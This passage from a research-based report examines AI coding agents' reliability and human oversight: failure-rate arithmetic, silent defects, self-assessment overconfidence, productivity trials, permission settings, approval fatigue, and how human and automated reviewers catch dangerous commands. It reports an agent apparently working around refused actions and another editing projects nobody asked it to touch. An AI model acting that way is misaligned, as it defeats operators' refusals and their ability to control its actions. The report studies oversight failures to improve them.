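The same agent would complete a ten-step job about 90% of the time. A builder who tries it mostly on short jobs could therefore see few failures, even though it fails on most long ones. To complete 99% of 100-step jobs, it would have to get about 99.99% of steps right.

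Builders more often have to reason in the other direction, from a clean record to the failure rate behind it. If an agent fails on a share *p* of its runs, the probability of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out values of *p* that would give the clean record a probability below 5%. The largest value that survives comes from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

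The 3 in the formula comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and from the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be about 3%. An agent with that failure rate would complete 100 runs without failing about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, and ruling out one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The formula gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or zero.

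Both calculations assume that errors at different steps are independent, but real agents' errors often aren't. An agent that runs the tests after each edit can fix its own mistakes, so it may complete far more than 37% of long jobs. An agent can also misidentify the live database at the third step, which makes every later step wrong too. When errors cluster like this, more jobs finish without any errors, but the remaining jobs suffer more damage. In an extreme case, an agent might get every step wrong in one job out of 100 and make no errors in the other 99. Its accuracy per step would still be 99%, but 99% of its jobs would be free of errors.

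Test runs can depend on each other too. A hundred repairs of the same date fault in the same test database are closer to one trial than to a hundred, and they are weak evidence of how the agent will handle a customer's database with ten years of odd records. Replacing the underlying model makes the old count less relevant. A hostile user also makes it less relevant, because the formula holds only if future jobs resemble past ones, and an attacker will look for one that doesn't.

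There is another assumption in the word "clean", which is that somebody would have noticed a failure.

### Defects that pass the checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people notice problems in an agent's work. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking a system's work at first, then letting it work on its own once it was doing a good job. The researchers then gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, in two rounds of three. Participants had to use a coding agent and get its code through automatic checks before submitting it. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

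In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task. For another, its code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. For the third, its code failed the checks and included a comment explaining why. In one silent defect, a billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would produce a nonzero balance.

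Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. They readily identified the visible failures, as expected, because the checks had to pass before anyone could finish. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix. Average confidence was barely higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). Confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether a silent defect remained. Dissanayake and colleagues report no separate confidence averages for correct code or for visible failures, so their results do not show whether people felt surer of sound code than of faulty code.

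Hardly anyone had simply skipped the checking. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached on a silent-defect task | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect in that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where people reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its work without telling it what to look for. In five cases, participants had proof of the defect but misread it.

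The time participants spent was a better sign than their confidence of whether they had resolved a silent defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved one and 5.8 when they didn't. They also went longer without typing when they resolved one, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Skill in Python also helped. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although one group had only six people and the other seven. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

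Seeing the agent fail may make people more attentive, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is only suggestive, though it is consistent with the older research on complacency. After seeing their first-round results, participants resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, while their confidence hardly changed.

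The 39% can't be treated as a general rate at which developers catch mistakes, because Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects that the checks would miss, and the detection rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. One participant also said the stakes felt too low to justify much effort. Still, a builder can use the figure to see how much a clean record depends on noticing failures. If a builder notices only 39% of failures, 100 apparently clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to nearly 8%, compared with 3% if the builder notices every failure.

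### Asking the agent

A builder who can't read everything may ask the agent whether the work is right, or ask another copy of the same model. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that typically span several files. After one agent wrote a patch, a second agent running on the same model inspected the patch and the surrounding code and estimated the probability that the patch worked. The second agent couldn't run the tests.

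| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Newer models have since replaced all three, and may estimate their own success more accurately. The estimates were nearly useless mainly because they differed so little between good and bad patches, and less because they were too high. A builder can correct for estimates that are always 40 points too high, but can't use them to tell good patches from bad if they are all about the same. For all three models, estimates made before writing code separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards, though the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was.

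The researchers also asked for estimates during the work. Confidence fell as the job went on in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A rule that stopped an agent when its confidence dropped would have been about as likely to stop a successful run as a failed one.

When the prompt told the reviewer to find bugs instead of judging whether the patch was correct, the reviewer gave at least a 70% chance of success to 45% of failing patches, down from 72%. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance, while the bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and gave it 25%. For GPT, however, the bug-hunting prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad patches equally, so subtracting a constant would have had the same benefit. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered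 them more for bad patches. The bug-hunting reviews cost about twice as much as the ordinary ones.

Agreement between models is also a poor reason for confidence. Before the work began, the three models predicted whether the task would succeed. They agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Three models that are overoptimistic in the same way give a builder hardly more information than one.

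### Do developers know whether an agent is helping them?

In early 2025, METR tested whether long experience with a tool corrects mistaken opinions of it (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When they used AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

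The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate. Economists predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

The trial is now dated. It covered a small group of experts working on large, mature projects with strict standards, and fewer than half of them had used Cursor before. It also measured time, not errors or damage. It is still of interest because the developers continued to believe that AI sped them up, even after experience that should have corrected them. They could see code appearing quickly, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI.

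Developers can also underestimate how much AI helps them. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked recruited programmers to write a simple web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, finished 55.8% faster. According to Lobentanzer, they estimated their own gain at only about 35%. Michels and colleagues conjecture that the gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse on mature code, which would account for both trials, but they know of no study designed to test this. Lobentanzer also describes a study of 252 physicians with AI note-taking software, in which 86.5% felt that they were spending less time on documentation, but this feeling had no overall association with the measured change.

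METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the newcomers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on speed in either group. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI speeds up work. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

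As trials have become harder to run, more of the evidence comes from self-reports. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median claimed increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the measure. Part of the difference may come from people doing extra tasks that AI makes quick but that aren't worth much. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

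In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a news report on METR's investigation of the company. METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Using other data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

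The volume of an agent's output is easy to count, but it can overstate how useful the agent is. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The calculation assumes that code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. A study of more than 100,000 developers by MIT and Wharton researchers suggests why the assumption matters. Agents that write code alongside a person raised the number of lines by 741% but the number of software releases by 20% (IT Brew, *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*).

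### Caution or error?

Builders who formed their opinion of agents from the tools of early 2025 are probably out of date, which is the best argument that builders are now too cautious and could give agents more freedom. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described newer models as materially speeding developers up. METR also tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, puts this figure at 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and says it doubles about every 128 days. Specialists have been surprised too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's own team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

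Excessive caution leads to mistakes that counts of an agent's failures leave out, because people make mistakes too. A builder who insists on ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 must wait for about 30,000 runs without a failure, while somebody does the job by hand and perhaps gets it wrong one time in 200.

But a more capable model is not necessarily dependable. A model may be able to complete a twelve-hour task and still fail at it half the time, and the best models in Kelly and colleagues' study were inconsistent even on questions they were able to answer. As agents improve, their remaining failures also become harder to study. If an agent fails one time in ten, its builder can see how it fails within a week, but if it fails once in 2,000 runs, the builder may not see any failures before it goes into use.

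Builders have the best grounds for confidence when they have run many trials that resemble the real job, and when a check that doesn't depend on the agent catches failures quickly. An agent that reformats dates in a test copy can meet these conditions within days. An agent that rebuilds the live bookings table twice a year would need fifty years to complete 100 trials, so its builder can only rehearse on copies and keep making them more like the live table.

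We can tell whether a builder is careful or mistaken only if someone writes down the expected failure rate before the runs begin. Suppose the builder predicts one failure in 20, and 600 varied and independently checked jobs produce none. The true rate is then probably below 0.5%, and the builder was too pessimistic. If the prediction is accurate and the builder still withholds a permission because the loss would be severe, the decision rests on the stakes, and more clean runs on easy jobs wouldn't show that it is wrong.

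Builders can test how well reviewers check the agent's work in the same way, by planting known defects in its real output, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, and counting how many the reviewers find. They can also have the agent propose risky commands without running them, then ask a specialist what each would have done, without revealing which ones they would have refused. If nearly all the refused commands would have been harmless and any damage from the rest easy to repair, the restriction does more harm than good. If even a few would have wiped the live bookings, the builders had good reason to refuse.

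## How much freedom do operators give agents in practice, and why?

Operators decide how much of an agent's work to check, and they can often change this with a single setting. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the fullest figures on what they choose. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets this gradual rise as a sign that trust builds steadily. But the same rise would appear if people got tired of approval prompts, or if cautious people stopped using the agent and bolder ones continued.

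### What the usage logs show

Anthropic studied two kinds of records from late 2025 and early 2026. Because it makes Claude Code, it could link one person's sessions and follow a job from start to finish. For agents that other companies build on its models, it could see only isolated tool calls, and it sampled 998,481 of them. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the records, so a Claude model classified them.

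Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the work between an operator's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic suggests that newcomers check each action in advance and so rarely need to step in, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, people who give agents more freedom still supervise them, but by watching them work instead of approving each action.

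Experienced users' higher interruption rate may not reflect closer supervision, because each of their turns may contain more actions. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a novice's prompt typically set off about five actions and an expert's about twelve. If new and experienced users differ by as much, interrupting 5% of turns would mean about one interruption per 100 actions, and interrupting 9% would mean about one per 133. The comparison is rough, because "novice" and "expert" describe how well people knew the subject of the task, not how long they had used the tool. The reasons for interrupting also had little to do with danger. The most common one, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

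For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. These early adopters interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. That rate stayed stable over the months, while the share of sessions in which an agent wrote practically all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, regardless of how much of the code it wrote. The developers were not passive, but most of their objections came after a turn had finished, when they could still have code rewritten but could no longer prevent an action such as deleting a table.

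The two sets of logs differ in how often the agent stops to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In Baumann and colleagues' data, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The studies had different users and classification methods, and either difference could explain the gap. Until someone explains it, operators have little reason to count on the agent to ask at the right moment.

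Anthropic estimated that, among tool calls by agents that other companies had built, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% had a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%). The model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from tests, or see any review that customers carried out elsewhere.

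The 0.8% is a share of individual calls, so it may make irreversible actions look rarer than they are for an operator. In the 400,000-session study, a typical session had about four turns of around ten actions each. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, about one in three such sessions would include one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of agents, such as those that email customers all day. Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make hundreds of small edits, so the share of agents that sometimes act irreversibly could be far above 0.8%.

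Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. Its evidence is that the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly, without the jumps that new models would have caused if capability alone had set the limit. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

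These figures support a claim about what agents can do, but not the claim that operators should give them more freedom. If an agent has an even chance of failing, an operator who won't leave it alone with the live bookings isn't wasting its abilities. The longest turns are also unrepresentative, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

### Watching, waiting and reviewing

Watching people work makes it easier to see how they supervise an agent once they stop approving each step. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw their workflow. The researchers started with an older model by Sheridan, in which a supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns. They revised it into seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review,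 teach, manual fix and update assets.

For the booking fault, the developer would write a plan that also serves as the agent's instructions. While the agent works, the developer either monitors it or waits. The developer then reviews the finished work and, if necessary, writes a new prompt (teach) or corrects the work by hand (manual fix). The developer may also add a lesson to a file that the agent reads at the start of every job (update assets).

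Developers insisted that waiting was different from monitoring. Some used the time to instruct other agents, and one watched YouTube. A log of permission settings therefore doesn't show whether anyone was watching an auto-approved session. Park and colleagues also analysed 102 discussion threads on Reddit. In the first 30, they tagged 366 passages about reviewing finished work, 204 about planning and 73 about monitoring. Both sources suggest that much of the effort comes before and after the agent acts, although online posts don't measure how people spend their time, and the 19 developers had seen Sheridan's model before they drew their own.

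Some developers automate part of the supervision. They have a second agent review the first one's work, or they write a hook, a small program that runs automatically at a fixed point, such as after every edit. One developer preferred hooks to written instructions because a hook runs every time, whereas an agent may give an instruction less weight as other text accumulates.

Few people seem to want constant interruptions. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often an agent checks in, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two more wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

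### Which actions people allow, refuse and check

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents compared different kinds of request:

| Response | Request or circumstance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| | Work in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
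| | Clearly bounded access | 81.3% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| | An action that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Full administrator rights | 56.1% |
| | Deletion of any kind | 23.4% |
| Check more carefully | Writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges | 76.6% |
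| | An unexpected request | 63.6% |

These rules are sensible and take account of reversibility. One interviewee relied on backups and version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, and preferred to make justified deletions by hand. But a rule about prompts works only if the operator reads them, and 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. The rules can also conflict, since read-only access to a project folder may include a file of passwords.

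An agent may keep pursuing the same goal after an operator refuses its request. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new method respected the refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others too. It had permission to make those edits, but nobody had asked for them. This is overreach, which means acting beyond what an operator asked for or authorised.

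Developers who carefully review an agent's code can still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who were using coding agents in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of that group, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of all developers who often did this was lowest for reading secrets (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%).

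This may be because reviewers can reread a code change whenever they like but have to judge a command before it runs, often in the middle of other work. A command's effects may also never appear in the code. A careful reviewer could check every line changed in the booking repair and still miss that the agent had emptied a table. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did. For four of the seven types of action, developers who inspected changes line by line gave approval without close review less often than other developers did, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

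Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard of and how carefully they approved actions. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully.

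This doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. The survey collected all its answers at one point in time, and people who approve carelessly may cause incidents and so know about them. Some unexamined approvals are also reasonable, such as letting an agent run the same tests for the fiftieth time. But developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions less carefully and were no more likely to use safeguards, which suggests that they don't make up for the extra freedom elsewhere.

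### Does freedom depend on the person or the task?

If operators matched freedom to risk, we might expect them to broadly agree on which jobs an agent can do alone. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Testing got a 4 or 5 from 53% of developers, and planning from 34%. The researchers then split up the variation in the ratings with a model of this form:

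$$y_{ij} = \mu + d_i + a_j + e_{ij}$$

Here *y* is developer *i*'s rating for activity *j*, and *μ* is the overall average. *d* is how far that developer's ratings tend to be above or below the average, *a* is the same for the activity, and *e* is the remainder. Differences between developers (*d*) accounted for 27.6% of the variance, and differences between activities (*a*) for 2.1%.

The 2.1% of variance attributed to activities shows how little developers agree about which activities suit agents, but this doesn't mean they ignore the task. Suppose one developer gives agents a 5 for testing and a 1 for planning, and another does the reverse. Both care a great deal about the task, but the two activities have the same average, so all the variance goes into the remainder, which made up 70.3% in this survey. An activity is also a crude guide to risk, since "testing" can include both running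 a harmless check and wiping a database to start afresh.

*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 448 developers at Microsoft, seems at first to contradict this. The developers described in their own words what they did and did not want AI to do, and three AI models then sorted 1,535 answers onto a five-level scale of autonomy. In 74% of the answers, the developer wanted at least to sign off the work before it took effect. Compared with ordinary development, the odds of accepting more autonomy were less than half as high for design and planning, and about two thirds higher for testing, code review and security.

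But in Choudhuri and colleagues' main model, task type and all the other measured factors together accounted for only 7% of the variance, while stable differences between people that the survey hadn't measured accounted for another 42%. People with more AI experience or more tolerance for risk tended to accept more autonomy, but people with more years of experience in software didn't. Both surveys suggest that an agent's freedom depends heavily on who is operating it. Wu and colleagues add that many products set permissions for a whole session or project, which makes them harder to vary by task.

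Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to grant agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned wanting an agent that was bounded (kept within set permissions), observable (open about what it was doing and why) or reversible (its actions easy to undo). Reversibility specifically came up in 19%. People who ask for these things want to limit the damage a mistake does as well as its probability, though a team that can undo more may also take more risks.

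### Trust, fatigue or selection?

There are at least three explanations for why experienced people delegate more. Their trust may be justified, because they have seen the agent succeed. They may have fallen into a habit or be suffering from approval fatigue, the decline in attention to approval prompts as they accumulate. Or the people may not have changed at all, because those who were comfortable with delegation from the start are the ones who keep using agents. The explanations make different predictions:

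| | Justified trust | Habit or fatigue | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person over time | Delegates more of the work the agent has done well | Checks less as prompts accumulate, whatever the agent's record | Delegates about as much as at the start |
| After a serious mistake | Takes back that kind of work | Is careful for a while, then lapses | May quit; those who stay change little |
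| Safe and dangerous actions | Checks the dangerous ones more | Treats them increasingly alike | Differs between people, but not with experience |

There is some evidence that operators' trust in agents is justified. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8% said they supervised an agent less once it had performed reliably, and 70.1% said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. In Anthropic's study of expertise, people who knew their subject well set off longer chains of actions and succeeded more often. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people of intermediate skill or better. But a model judged both skill and success from the same transcript, so a smooth session may have made the person look more expert.

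Other evidence suggests that people are delegating more to agents than the agents' reliability justifies. In Baumann and colleagues' data, users were moving towards having agents write almost all the code, even though those changes introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote everything. The kinds of work may also have differed, which could explain part of the gap.

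Trust doesn't always grow with use, either. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), the trust of students learning to use GitHub Copilot more often rose after first use and fell after extended use. These findings may not apply to professionals using agents.

The evidence for fatigue is more direct. Salerno and colleagues found that 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, which people probably under-report. One interviewee initially worried about permissions but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another described reading nothing when they had three hours to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues warn that software that learns from past approvals could wrongly treat approvals given out of fatigue as preferences.

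Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. It takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, and in its experiment, paid testers missed more dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. But the 97% alone could also mean that nearly all the commands were safe, and the comparison with plans is imperfect because people can reject a plan as a matter of taste. Many users had already stopped seeing most prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypassPermissions mode, and 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run unasked.

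Self-selection is harder to detect, because people who stop using the agent are missing from the later data. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 of them always use auto-approve while the other 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users quit, 20 of the remaining 50 use auto-approve. The rate has doubled from 20% to 40%, as it did in Anthropic's study, without anyone changing their behaviour. Anthropic's curve covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study was published on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged at least about five a day, so they were hardly typical new users who had simply gained experience.

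The surveys have a similar limitation. Wu and colleagues recruited only current users, and they note that their results don't describe developers who have stopped using agents. Novices might be more likely to stop. In Anthropic's study of expertise, they abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else, though abandoning a session isn't the same as abandoning the tool.

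Product design could also explain part of the rise. When Anthropic collected its data, Claude Code asked for approval by default, and some people may have taken dozens of sessions to find the setting that turned the prompts off, or to bother using it. Now that auto mode is the default, new users will appear to delegate far more than earlier ones did, even if they trust the agent no more.

Anthropic could measure selection with the records it already has, because it can link sessions to accounts. Let *N* be the rate of auto-approve among all newcomers, *L* the rate among experienced users, and *E* the rate among those same experienced users when they were new. Then

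$$L - N = (L - E) + (E - N)$$

The first bracket measures how much people changed, and the second measures how much the group differed from other newcomers to begin with. If *N* is 20%, *L* is 40% and *E* turns out to be 30%, selection accounts for half of the rise.

Following the same people can also reveal changes that don't show up in averages. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 77% of the participants matched across six months rated their productivity the same both times. Over the same period, the share who said some aspect of their working experience had got worse rose from 14% to 27%. A similar study of permissions would need to record each person's settings, the jobs they delegated and the failures they noticed, and keep track of those who quit.

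To find out whether people turn on auto-approve out of trust or fatigue, researchers could look at what happens just before they do. A run of successful jobs would suggest trust, while a burst of prompts late in the day would suggest fatigue. A more convincing test would be to give two groups the same agent and tasks in a test environment, but show one group a prompt for every command and the other only for commands that could do lasting damage. If justified trust is the main cause, both groups should turn on auto-approve at about the same rate, because they see the same record of successes and failures. If fatigue is the main cause, the group with more prompts should turn it on sooner.

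## Does asking a person to approve each action prevent harm?

Builders add approval prompts to agents so that a person can stop a harmful action before it happens. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of the 21 agent products it examined in April 2026 asked people to approve actions during the work. But the prompts take up time and prevent little harm if people approve whatever appears.

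### Why ask a person at all?

Wang and colleagues argue that an agent's instructions never fully describe what its operator wants. A request such as "fix this bug" doesn't settle whether the agent may empty a table to do it, and a better model can't recover information that nobody wrote down. The developer at the booking company may know that the table shouldn't be rebuilt this afternoon because a colleague is about to show the test copy to a customer. A second model that checks the agent's actions lacks that information too, and hostile text that misleads the agent might also mislead the second model.

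An approval prompt comes before an action can do any damage, unlike a review of finished work. It also leaves the decision to a person who has authority over the system and can be held accountable for that decision.

Wang and colleagues also cite industry practice as evidence, since none of the 21 products relied on a model alone to judge whether an action fitted the user's intent. That evidence soon became outdated. OpenAI released an automated reviewer for Codex the same month, and Anthropic made its own the default in August. But the argument about missing information doesn't depend on industry practice.

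For a prompt to prevent harm, the dangerous action has to trigger one, and the operator has to read it, understand what the action would do and be able to refuse. If each probability below assumes that the earlier steps went right, then

$$P(\text{stopped}) = p_{\text{prompt}} \times p_{\text{read}} \times p_{\text{understand}} \times p_{\text{refuse}}$$

With 80% at every step, prompts would stop only about 41% of dangerous actions.

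Users often turn off approval prompts for some or all actions. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have turned prompts off for a session or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Many of the rules they write, such as one allowing every Python program, cover almost anything the agent might run. When prompts do appear, people may not read them. Wu and colleagues found that even among developers who review code carefully, a majority often approved some kind of action without close review.

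Reading an approval prompt isn't enough to prevent harm if the prompt shows only a command. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it also approves everything inside the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, traces 105 of them partly to failures of user review. Of those, 80 involved auto-approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts, with some overlap. Damage reports can't show how often prompts work, because an operator who refuses a bad command has no damage to report.

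Being able to refuse an action can also give a person less control than it appears to. An operator with a deadline may have no other way to finish the job. If the operator does refuse, the agent may try to reach the same result another way, as one person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues suspected Codex of doing. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that tools let people rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

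### One dangerous command among many safe ones

The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code prompts doesn't show how carefully people read them, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands and a person who never looks approves 100%. To tell these reviewers apart, researchers need to test them on commands already known to be dangerous.

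Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of its automated reviewer on the same commands.

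The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated reviewer blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated reviewer blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Automated reviewer allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

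Having a person approve whatever the automated reviewer lets through would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%, if that person performed like these testers. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed tended to be harder for the testers to catch too.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in people supervising agents, and it resembles the lapses in the 1993 flight-simulator experiments. Some of the decline may come from differences between people, since testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous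 commands even early on, when they had seen few prompts. Showing them fewer prompts would not have been enough to make most of them notice.

Builders choosing which actions need approval should consider how many prompts the reviewer will get. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests pile up. In the simulation, asking about more actions catches more harm up to a point, then catches less. Suppose ten prompts a day would cover 60% of an agent's dangerous actions and the reviewer would catch half of those, or 30% of the total. A hundred prompts might cover all of them, but if the reviewer then caught only one in ten, the total would fall to 10%. Turan hasn't yet fitted the simulation to real reviewers, so it doesn't establish how many prompts are too many in practice.

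### How far can the experiment be trusted?

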